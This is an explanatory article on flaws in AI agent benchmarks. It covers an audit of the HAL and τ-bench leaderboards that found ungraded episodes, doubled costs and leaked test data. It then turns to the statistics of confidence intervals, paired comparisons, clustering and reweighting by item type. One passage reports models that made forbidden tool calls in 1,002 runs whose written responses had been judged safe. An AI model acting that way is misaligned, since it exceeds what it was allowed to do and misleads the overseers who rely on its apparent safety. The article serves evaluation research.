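HAL ran τ-bench's 50 airline tasks with two scaffolds. Tool Calling was built for that benchmark, while HAL's own Generalist scaffold works on many benchmarks. On HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page, OpenAI's o4-mini with high reasoning effort shared first place with 56% using Tool Calling but scored 18% using the Generalist.

Liu pooled the results of all the models on the tasks that involve the database, about 41 of the 50. The Generalist agent scored 30%, 13 points behind the Tool Calling agent. Only 51% of the Generalist's episodes had reached the grader, compared with 98% of Tool Calling's, and HAL had stored the rest as failures. Liu graded these episodes under the benchmark's own rule by replaying the recorded actions, without running any model again. The Generalist's score rose to 43%, which closed a gap that a reader could easily have blamed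 on the agent being general.

If HAL had left out the ungraded episodes, it would have overstated the Generalist's success rate. Out of every 100 Generalist episodes, 51 reached the grader and 30 of those passed, a success rate of 59%. Liu graded the other 49 and found 13 successes, or 27%, which brings the overall rate to 43%. Counting all 49 as failures would give 30%.

Nine models ran with both scaffolds. These are their success rates on the same tasks:

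| Model | Tool Calling, all graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |

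Tool Calling's average lead also falls from 14 points to less than 1 when each model counts equally, so the result doesn't depend on how Liu pooled the runs. The scaffolds may still suit different models. o3 scores 11 points higher with Tool Calling, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 11 points higher with the Generalist. But several models had only one Generalist run, in which a single task is worth more than 2 points.

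Liu checked the method on episodes that HAL had already graded. Rerunning the grader at the recorded ending gave the recorded result for all 1,951 episodes. Replaying only the agent's own actions matched the recorded result for 97% of Tool Calling episodes and 84% of Generalist ones. In almost all the Generalist mismatches, HAL had passed the episode and the replay failed it, so the corrected 43% is more likely to be too low than too high.

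τ-bench grades the database and the information the customer received, so it does not give an agent a zero just for breaking off a conversation, although that would be a reasonable rule. More seriously, τ-bench's own rule is often wrong. HAL's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known problems, such as incorrect answer keys or contradictory policies. Liu's re-grade shows that HAL had applied τ-bench's rule unevenly, but a score of 43% is still a poor measure of how well the agent would serve real customers.

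### Doubled costs and misattributed actions

HAL also publishes each run's cost and marks the entries with the best trade-off between accuracy and cost. It calculated costs from logs that could record one model call twice, as an outer call and as a call nested inside it, and it added up both. Liu recalculated the costs from the outer calls alone and found that HAL had doubled them in 70 of 134 runs. Over the 133 runs with usable data, HAL's total cost was 36.5% too high.

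If HAL had doubled every cost, the entries would have stayed in the same order. But the leaderboard listed Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort at $149.98, double the actual cost of about $75. Another Claude Opus 4.1 entry, which scored two points lower, was listed at $69.78. If that figure was correct, the extra two points cost about $5, not $80.

τ-bench's records of agents' actions had a similar fault. Its grader carries out the reference actions with the same function the agent uses, and that function adds every action to one list. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 archived records. A researcher who counted correct bookings from these lists would credit agents with some they never made.

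People find many evaluation faults by reading logs. HAL's team had used a scaffold called Few Shot from τ-bench's official code. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that an automated analysis of the logs revealed leaked test data in the scaffold. Its file of worked examples contained items from the test set, and HAL removed the scaffold's results in December 2025.

The scores alone would not have revealed the leak. On the database tasks, only five of the nine models did better with Few Shot, which included the leaked examples, than with Tool Calling. GPT-4.1 scored 51% with Few Shot and 29% with Tool Calling, but DeepSeek V3 scored 22% and 38%. The two scaffolds may also differ in other ways, so these figures don't measure how much the leak helped.

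### Errors introduced by re-grading

Re-grading saved outputs is simple when the grader only reads text, but re-grading an agent's work may also require the software to rebuild the environment the agent acted in. Liu therefore treats each re-grade as a new measurement that needs its own checks.

Re-grading can change a ranking even when it is done correctly. τ²-bench's maintainers fixed a problem with its banking test, announced the fix and published the scores from before and after it. Among 17 submissions, one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Because they disclosed the change, this was not drift, although the old score may remain in papers that copied it.

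τ²-bench's command for re-grading saved files produced wrong scores on some telecom tasks. Some of these tasks have a "solo" mode, in which the agent works without a simulated customer. The command has to recognise this mode to set up the right environment, but it misread four files and set up the wrong one. The recorded actions then produced different results, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. The command warned about individual mismatches but did not stop or report an error. Someone who saw only the 17%, and not the old score, might think the agent was weak.

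To find the cause of each change, Liu installed four builds of τ²-bench side by side and varied the grading code and the task data separately. As a check, Liu re-graded Claude Opus 4.5 on the banking tasks with the official version and reproduced the official score of 24.74% exactly.

### Confirmation, corrections and limits

Liu reported the HAL errors publicly on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three on their own archive, replied on 7 October and added disclosures to the leaderboard. An outside contributor to τ²-bench proposed a fix for the mode check and an option to stop a re-grade with too many mismatches. τ²-bench's maintainers had not yet accepted that option when Liu's paper appeared in early November.

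Fixing the code doesn't correct results already posted. HAL calculated its leaderboard rows once, and its archives are frozen. HAL had stopped adding new models before the audit, so the errors are unlikely to mislead anyone choosing among the latest models, but the old numbers can still circulate in papers and downloaded data.

Liu had to correct the audit as well. In the September report, Liu counted an episode as graded only if the reference actions came at the end of its record. In 73 Generalist episodes, roughly a tenth of the total, those actions were in the middle, so Liu wrongly classed the episodes as ungraded. Liu posted a correction on 2 November, and the figures above include it.

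The audit has one author and covers two leaderboards. Liu expects similar errors elsewhere because many agent tests have the same kind of design, but did not survey other leaderboards. HAL's confirmation makes the findings about that leaderboard fairly secure. The errors affect finer comparisons, such as whether a general scaffold loses accuracy or which agent gives the best value for money, but not which generation of models appears stronger.

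### Failed runs missing from the reports

There is wider evidence that evaluation software hides failures. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the main score. The paper split one repository into two cases, for a total of 51. Of these, 31 dropped failures without a visible count, 11 mixed them into the score, and 9 recorded them elsewhere.

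How an evaluator treats missing answers can change the size of a lead. On SWE-bench Verified, the scaffolds SWE-agent and Agentless ran the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 if the evaluator leaves them out. Counting them as failures can penalize an agent because the evaluator's computer crashed, but leaving them out can reward an agent for giving up on difficult tasks.

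Masters and colleagues also re-graded saved outputs under different rules:

| Benchmark | What they changed | Largest difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Code that runs the test or extracts the answer | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | Code that runs the test or extracts the answer | 1.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rules or a language model as the grader | 4.2 |
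| τ-bench (customer service) | Comparing databases or lists of actions | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | Beating the median entry or winning gold | 20.9 |

The largest difference, on MLE-Bench, is probably the least worrying because it comes from using different standards: 34.2% of submissions beat the median and 13.3% won gold. Readers need only know which standard applies. On τ-bench, each grader is meant to measure whether the agent completed its task, yet switching between them reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A grader that compares lists of actions would also give misleading results on HAL's archives unless someone first removed the original grader's actions.

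Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a rollout card with each score. The card contains the full record of every run, the rules that turned those records into the score, and a "drops manifest", which lists what the calculation used and what it left out. Readers can then rescore the same runs under a different rule without paying to run the agents again.

Researchers can also use full records to answer questions that weren't part of the original study. Masters and colleagues took 4,855 runs from a safety benchmark in which the model's written response had been judged safe, and found that the model had made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 of them.

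Rollout cards don't stop researchers from publishing only their best results. They also depend on accurate records. A card made from one of HAL's affected airline logs would preserve the grader's actions along with the agent's, and rerunning the released code would reproduce the same mistake.

### Cheap checks for silent errors

Liu suggests publishing a few numbers that the evaluation software already has. If HAL had printed "graded 51%" next to the Generalist's accuracy, readers would have known something was wrong. For costs, the software can divide the usage from all logged calls by the usage from the outer calls alone. A ratio of exactly 2 almost certainly means the software counted the usage twice.

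Every logged action should be labeled as coming from the agent, the simulated customer or the grader. Researchers could then remove the grader's actions without guessing which ones they are from their position in the log. Such guessing caused the error in Liu's first report. Liu also recommends that the grader replay its reference actions in a separate environment or write them to a separate list.

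Each score should come with the exact versions of the grader and task data. A re-grade should list which tasks changed and stop if too many tool results differ from the recorded ones. This would have caught the error in the telecom re-grade, which reporting the graded fraction would have missed because the grader did run.

When maintainers re-grade a leaderboard, a table of scores before and after the change shows how much of a rise came from the new grader. τ²-bench published one for banking, and Terminal-Bench published a similar comparison for version 2.1, in which most agents scored higher than before. From version 2.0.0, τ²-bench puts old and new results on separate tabs and warns readers not to compare them.

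People who adapt a benchmark to other software can give the same kind of warning. Inspect Evals lists the known differences between its version of the banking test and the original. Its version leaves out the original's default search set-up, which needs outside services, and Inspect Evals tells users that their scores are not directly comparable with those on the official leaderboard.

For errors found after publication, Liu recommends storing a machine-readable errata file with the data. The file would list each error, the affected records and the rule for correcting them. This is better than a notice on a website, which people who get the data elsewhere may never see. The file would still not reach anyone who downloaded the data before it existed and never updated their copy.

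An errata file is useful only if it identifies the affected items. In July 2026, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set to be broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, but it did not publish a verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't use its findings to recalculate old scores on the sound tasks. Ganhotra (2026) criticises this omission in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* and wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and, where part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, a separate score for that part.

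### Graders that run normally but apply a bad rule

A grader can pass all of Liu's checks and still mark correct work as wrong. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research tasks, looked for such cases by hand. Task writers explained why GPT-6 Astra had failed their tasks, and reviewers compared these explanations with the agent's logs and files. After about 60 runs, they had found that the grading rejected some correct results, which made the pass rate too low. This work takes time and expert knowledge of physics.

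Software can do some of the searching for faults. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that looks for faulty tasks and graders, in some cases by reading logs of agents' attempts. The researchers checked 25 major faults that the system had reported in SWE-bench Verified and fully confirmed 92% of them. This check did not measure how many faults the system misses. Removing tasks with faults found in the logs raised scores by an average of 10.5% and changed leaderboard rankings.

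Using a language model as the grader is not a reliable solution. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared a language model's verdicts with the official grader's on 2,160 episodes of τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. The model gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked again, but it agreed with the official grader on only 56.2% of episodes. This disagreement alone doesn't show which was wrong, since the official grader makes mistakes too. But in 11 episodes the agent had made a forbidden change to the database, and the model passed at least 10 of them. A stronger model used as the grader passed 6. A simple rule that checked whether the database should have changed and whether it had caught all 11.

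## How large must a gain be before it counts as one?

A model's score depends partly on luck, even when the grading is faultless. The test includes only a sample of the questions it could have asked, and a model that answers a question correctly on one run may get it wrong on the next. Before treating a small gain as progress, evaluators need to know how large a gain luck alone could produce.

### The standard error of an accuracy

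Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a randomly chosen question correctly. Its result on one question is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the average result is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × (0 − p)² = p(1 − p)

If the n questions are independent, their variances add up to np(1 − p). Accuracy is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error:

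SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that scores 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23/198) = 0.030, or 3.0 points. Averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 77% plus or minus 5.9 points, or about 71% to 83%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true accuracy.

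The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. An interval of 3 points either way would take about 760 questions, and one of 1 point either way about 6,800. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

The formula treats the test as a random sample from a much larger set of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two things a score could measure, "benchmark accuracy" on the fixed questions and "generalized accuracy" on all questions like them. For benchmark accuracy, only the randomness in the model's answers matters, so the formula gives an interval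 that is too wide. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. People who cite a leaderboard usually care about generalized accuracy, since they already have the answers to the benchmark's own questions.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose two models attempt the same 500 items. The first solves 350 and the second solves 360:

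| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 320 | 30 |
| First model wrong | 40 | 110 |

The second model leads by 10 items, or 2.0 points. If we had only the two totals, we would add the variances of the two scores. The standard error of the difference would be √((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28)/500), or 2.9 points.

A paired comparison uses the difference on each item instead. That difference is +1 on 40 items, −1 on 30 and 0 on the other 430. Its average is 0.02 and its variance is 70/500 − 0.02² = 0.1396, so the standard error is √(0.1396/500), or 1.7 points. The 430 items where the models agree add nothing to the difference, so the effect of an unusually easy or hard set of items mostly cancels out.

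The 95% interval for the gain runs from −1.3 to 5.3 points if the two models' results are paired by item, and from −3.6 to 7.6 if they are not. Both intervals include zero. If two equally good models disagreed on 70 items, one would beat the other by at least 40 to 30 about 28% of the time.

With 70 disagreements, the second model would need a lead of about 3.3 points for the paired interval to exclude zero, compared with 5.6 points for the unpaired one. A model that is truly 3.3 points better would pass this test only about half the time, because chance variation would often put its measured lead below the threshold. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 4.7 points here.

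Separate error bars for each model can't replace a paired comparison. In the example, the models' intervals are about 70% ± 4 and 72% ± 4, which overlap heavily. If the second model had solved 12 items that the first missed, and the first had solved 2 that the second missed, the totals and error bars could have been the same. But the paired standard error would have been 0.7 points, and the interval for the gain would have been 0.5 to 3.5 points, which excludes zero. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same objection to leaderboards that print one error bar per model, because the uncertainty of a comparison depends on which two models are compared.

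Pairing requires the results for each item, which many developers don't publish. When only the totals are available, the standard error of a single score can serve as an approximation. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, it is close to the paired standard error of a difference. For a model at 79% on SWE-bench Verified, it is 1.8 points, so a new entry would need a lead of about 3.6 points, or two standard errors. The benchmark's new records in 2025 typically added 0.8 points, and few would count as gains by themselves, although a dozen of them can add up to one.

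### Items that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the items are independent. Many tests ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all its questions wrong. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for related items:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

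Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same group. When a model tends to get both items in a pair right or both wrong, most of the products are positive and the error grows. In a paired comparison, evaluators can apply the same formula to the differences between the models.

Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. DROP's nearly 10,000 questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51, so the number of questions per passage doesn't determine the effect by itself.

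If each group has m items and results within a group have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the results were independent. Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* using GSM-Symbolic, which creates many school mathematics problems from each template by changing details such as the numbers, and found a correlation of about 0.74. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.74 ≈ 7.7, so the 100 problems provide as much information as about 13 independent ones.

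Qiu then drew many such sets of problems. The model's scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from ten templates and 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals had almost the same width in both cases. With ten templates, they contained the model's score on the full collection only 51% of the time.

Analysing the groups afterwards works poorly when there are few of them, because the evaluator has little evidence of how much groups differ. Resampling whole templates raised the figure to 85%, and widening the ordinary interval with a correlation estimated from other questions brought it close to 95%. Grouping matters much less in SWE-bench Verified, where the groups are 12 software projects and the typical correlation is about 0.03. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

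### Small tests and the bootstrap

The bell curve is a poor approximation when a test is small or a score is near 0% or 100%. If a model solves all 20 questions on a test, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though the model could miss some of another 20 questions.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true accuracies. Nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using a bell curve, contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time on tests with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The 95% Wilson interval includes every accuracy p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from p rather than from the observed score.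 For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.

The Bayesian method starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely and then updates on the results, which gives almost the same range here. The simulations favored this method somewhat because they also drew the true accuracies evenly from 0% to 100%. But it generally did no worse than the bell curve when Bowyer and colleagues drew them from other distributions. For the 198 questions at 77%, the Wilson interval runs from 70.7% to 82.3%, so the choice of method makes little difference.

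The bootstrap gives an interval for a metric when there is no simple formula for one. The evaluator draws as many items as the test contains, at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then calculates the metric on the drawn items and repeats the process, often 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two models, the evaluator scores both on the same items in each draw.

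This method can't make up for a small test. If all 20 answers are correct, every resample also scores 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow on small samples. The evaluator also has to resample the right unit. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets in one run and reports a tiny error because n is a million. The packets share one simulated network and one random seed, so the researcher has only one observation.

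A current benchmark shows how much precision can vary within one results table. Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026), in *VANTAGE-Bench*, tested 17 models on images and video, mostly from fixed cameras in places such as warehouses and roads. They published a bootstrap interval for every model on each of eight tasks. These are four of them:

| Task | Units resampled | Typical 95% interval or range across models |
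|---|---|---|
| Find the object that a phrase describes | 3,276 | ±1.0 |
| Answer questions about a video | 1,195 | ±2.4 to ±2.9 |
| Follow one object through a video | 200 | ±1.3 to ±4.6 |
| Decide whether an event happened | 163 | ±7.5 |

Bhat and colleagues conclude that a 2-point difference is meaningful on the first task but not on the last, where Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.1. Judging by the two models' separate intervals, even that gap of nearly 6 points could be due to chance, although a paired analysis might show whether it is.

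For the tracking task, Bhat and colleagues resampled whole tracks because neighbouring video frames are similar. They resampled the items in the first task individually, even though the 4,281 items in that task and a related pointing task come from only 1,864 images. The ±1.0 interval is therefore probably a little too narrow.

### Repeated runs and training seeds

A model's answers also vary between runs on the same items. The standard error of a single run already includes this variation, so evaluators shouldn't add it again. Miller and Wang both split the variance of a result into two parts:

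total variance = variance between items + average variance within an item

Part of the variance in a benchmark score exists because some items are harder than others, and the rest because the model doesn't always give the same answer to an item. If an evaluator runs each item K times and averages the results, the second part shrinks by a factor of K and the first stays the same.

Repeating a run on the same tasks measures only part of the uncertainty in a score. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model Devstral-2 ten times on SWE-bench Verified and got an average of 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. For 500 tasks, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for a single run. Run-to-run variation accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in a single run's score, and the rest comes from the choice of tasks.

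Pairing cancels much of the variation between items but not the randomness in the answers. Wang found that this randomness was then usually the larger part, which makes averaging more valuable. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two typical models would need to differ by 11 points in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and adding averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

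Miller gives a similar calculation for a test with 198 questions of widely varying difficulty. Running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest gain that the test can detect 80% of the time from 13.2 points to 7.5. One of the variances in that example should be 1/12, not 1/9. Correcting it changes the figures to 12.9 and 6.8 but doesn't change the conclusion.

Whether a limited budget should go to more questions or more runs depends on which part of the variance is larger. NIST's summary compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On one, about reading small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others, so more questions would help most. On the other, about judging logical arguments, repeated answers to the same question varied more, so extra runs would be more useful than on the first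 task. Keller and colleagues separate these effects with a mixed model, a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In tests of 22 AI models, this often gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for averaging because it can change the score. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, it lowered the average score of one model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% in the same scaffold.

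Researchers who claim that a training method is better also need to train the model several times with different random seeds, since rerunning one finished model can't show whether its training was lucky. With few seeds, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so the multiplier of 1.96 is too small. It should be 2.26 for ten seeds and 4.30 for three. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, the interval for the average score is ±0.7 points with ten seeds and ±2.5 with three.

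The common methods cover different kinds of uncertainty:

| Method | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error or item bootstrap, one run | Choice of items and randomness in answers | Links between items, luck in training |
| Clustered standard error | The same, for items in groups | Luck in training; unreliable with few groups |
| Spread of repeated runs on the same items | Randomness in answers | Choice of items, luck in training |
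| Spread across training seeds on the same items | Luck in training and randomness in answers | Choice of items |

### How often researchers check

Many researchers claim a better method without testing whether the gain is statistically significant. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. Of these, 126 covered classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, and 221 covered segmentation, which means outlining a structure in an image. More than 80% of the papers claimed that their method outperformed others, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested the difference for significance.

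Classification papers that used a test set typically had 500 images in it, and the typical gain in accuracy was 1 point, or five images. If two methods disagree on 50 of the 500 images, the paired standard error is 1.4 points, which is larger than the gain. Christodoulou and colleagues estimate that confirming a gain of this size would take a test set at least eight times as large.

They also estimated the probability that each paper's top method was really no better than the runner-up. It exceeded 5% in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers. A claim with a 6% chance of being wrong is still probably right, so this doesn't mean that 86% of the classification claims were false. More worryingly, the probability exceeded 30% in 58% of classification papers and 25% of segmentation papers.

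The papers didn't report how often their methods succeeded on the same images, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated this from other datasets. The conclusions held when they varied the estimate, but the figure for any single paper is rough. Medical imaging has unusually small test sets, so the percentages may not apply to other fields.

### Many entries and a lucky leader

A 95% interval is meant for one comparison chosen in advance, but readers can make hundreds on a leaderboard. Twenty models form 190 pairs. If all twenty were equally good, nine or ten pairs (about 5%) would appear to differ significantly. VANTAGE-Bench has 17 models and eight tasks, which allow 1,088 comparisons. On the same assumption, about 54 of them would look significant by chance.

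The top entry is a special problem because people choose it for its high score. Suppose the twenty equal models take the 500-item test from the earlier example, and the difference between any two scores has a standard error of 1.7 points. On average, the leader would score about 2.2 points above the group's average. With 100 models, the expected lead over the average rises to 3.0 points. This can happen without cheating or changes to the pipeline, and each new entry is another chance to set a record.

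One remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. A researcher who compares a new model with 19 rivals would use a threshold of 0.26% for each, and the lead needed on the 500-item test would rise from 3.3 points to about 5.0. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes real gains easier to miss.

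Where possible, retesting the leader on new items is better than correcting for multiple comparisons. Its earlier luck doesn't carry over, and the researcher can name the one comparison that matters before seeing the new results. The correction also works only if the researcher counts every attempt. Someone who tries 50 versions of a model on the same test set and reports the best one has made at least 50 comparisons, even if the paper contains only one.

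### Narrow intervals around wrong scores

All these methods measure how much a score would vary by chance if the evaluation pipeline stayed the same, so they cannot detect an error that the pipeline makes every time. For example, the text classifier that scored 99.66% on MassSpecGym without being given a spectrum would have had an interval of roughly 0.1 points either way.

In a similar case on VANTAGE-Bench, Cosmos-Reason2-32B scored 4.35 at locating objects, with an interval of ±0.91, while the smaller 8B version scored 83.88. Bhat and colleagues attribute the low score to the larger model's output format, not to poor vision. The interval correctly indicates that the model would score about 4 again on similar images, but it does not measure how well the model can locate objects. They note that their intervals cover only the sampling of items, not the effect of changing the prompt or generation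 settings.

Adding test items can even make a false gain more convincing. Suppose two models are equally good, but a new grader gives the second one 3 extra points. On the 500-item test, with a standard error of 1.7 points, the difference would be statistically significant about 44% of the time. On a test with 5,000 similar items, the standard error would fall to 0.5 and the false gain would almost always be significant.

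Evaluators can account for some of the pipeline's effects in their statistical analysis by deliberately varying parts of it. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks, including nine from HAL, the Princeton leaderboard. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that chance and test conditions don't affect the comparison. Reliability was at least 0.93 for rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves, regardless of scaffold.

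Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because most of HAL's benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. An interval based on tasks alone leaves out the uncertainty from having so few scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues' method can also count a fault as a real effect. Their data include HAL's airline tasks, where half of the Generalist scaffold's episodes never reached the grader, so part of the apparent scaffold effect there may be a grading error.

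The paired formula also works for a bridging run. The evaluator counts the items that only the old pipeline marks correct and the items that only the new one does, then uses both counts to estimate the pipeline's effect and an interval for it.

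## Why report results separately for different kinds of test item?

An overall score is an average over different kinds of item, so it depends on how many of each kind the test contains. A group of similar items, such as the hard ones or those about law, is called a stratum. If stratum k makes up a share wₖ of the test and the model scores sₖ on it, the overall score is

S = Σ wₖsₖ

Suppose a model solves 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones. On a test with 80% easy items, it scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%. On a test with 90% easy items, it scores 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85%. The changed mix alone produces the 5-point gain. Confidence intervals don't reveal this, because each score is correct for its own mix of items.

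The mix can also change which model leads. A second model that solves 85% of easy items and 70% of hard ones would beat the first model by 82% to 80% on the first test but lose to it by 85% to 83.5% on the second.

On one current coding benchmark, which of two models ranks higher depends on the share of hard tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presents a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro with 642 tasks and scores 51 of them separately as a Hard split. Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 94.9% of all the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 solves 93.2%, but on the Hard split Gemini solves only 58.8% and Sonnet solves 88.2%. These figures imply that Gemini solves about 98% of the remaining tasks and Sonnet about 94%. Hard tasks make up 8% of the benchmark, and if they made up more than about 13%, Sonnet would rank higher overall.

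It's less clear how often the mix changes rankings in practice. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) simulated tests of 1,000 questions with different subject mixes, including those of two existing evaluations. The broad order of the models could stay the same when the mix changed, but some pairs swapped places, and the model a user would pick sometimes changed. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) applied three weightings to results on MMLU's 57 subjects, including one that doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects, and found that the scores changed without affecting the ranking. We would expect this if the better models were better at nearly everything, because a model that leads on every kind of question stays ahead under any mix, provided both models take the same test.

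### Ahead on every kind of item but behind overall

If the two models take tests with different mixes, the better one can lose. Here is an invented example:

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 360 of 400 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 400 of 500 (80.0%) |
| New model | 279 of 300 (93%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 369 of 500 (73.8%) |

The new model is better on both kinds of item but scores 6.2 points lower overall because it was tested on twice as many hard ones. This is Simpson's paradox, which Blyth named in 1972 after Edward H. Simpson, who had written about it in 1951 (*Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, 2021). It can affect a leaderboard whenever entries can skip items or the maintainers add harder ones over time.

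Less dramatically, an average can also hide a decline in one context. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute made it worse on others. The pooled results showed no such side effect, but splitting them by context showed significant declines on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but it can happen even when the models face the same mix of questions.

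### Reweighting to one mix

The remedy is to apply the same mix to both models' stratum scores. On an 80:20 mix, the new model in the table scores 0.8 × 93 + 0.2 × 45 = 83.4% and the old one scores 80.0%. On a 60:40 mix, they score 73.8% and 70.0%. The new model leads on both mixes, though its lead varies slightly, from 3.4 to 3.8 points.

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used this method to correct for the uneven loss of test items. It rewrote benchmark questions in different people's writing styles and kept only the versions that passed a check against the original. The pass rate varied with difficulty, so the remaining set could contain too many easy questions. The researchers grouped the questions by difficulty and gave each group the weight it had in the original benchmark. They measured difficulty by the average score of the models under test, which is convenient, but adding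 a model could move questions between groups.

Reweighting needs a group label for every item. Ideally, the evaluator also publishes each model's result on every item, so that others can try a different grouping. The evaluator should fix the groups and weights before seeing the results. Even then, the method assumes the items within a group are interchangeable. If the hard items in this year's test are harder than last year's, giving them the same total weight won't make the scores comparable.

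Reweighting cannot make up for missing evidence. If a model attempted only ten hard items and hard items carry 20% of the weight, each one is worth 2 points of the overall score.

### Eight kinds of forecasting series

Benchmark designers can avoid much of this by fixing the mix at the start. Xue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *QUITOBENCH*, which uses 1,290 series of traffic data from services run by Alipay, a Chinese payment company. They measured the strength of each series' long-term trend, the strength of its daily pattern (seasonality), and how regular the signal is overall (forecastability). Rating each property as high or low gives eight types, and the benchmark contains about 160 series of each. The labels come from the training data, so no model's test score could influence them.

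Under this classification, the series in older collections are unevenly distributed across types. In GIFT-Eval, a widely used forecasting benchmark, 50.7% of the series are low on all three properties. In the datasets used to test the Timer model, the most common type makes up either 65.8% or 76.2% of the series (the paper gives both figures).

These are the average errors of the two models with the best overall ranks. CrossFormer is a small model trained on the benchmark's own training data. Chronos-2 is a foundation model, meaning it was trained on a large collection of other series and forecasts here without further training.

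| Seasonality | Trend | Forecastability | Chronos-2 | CrossFormer |
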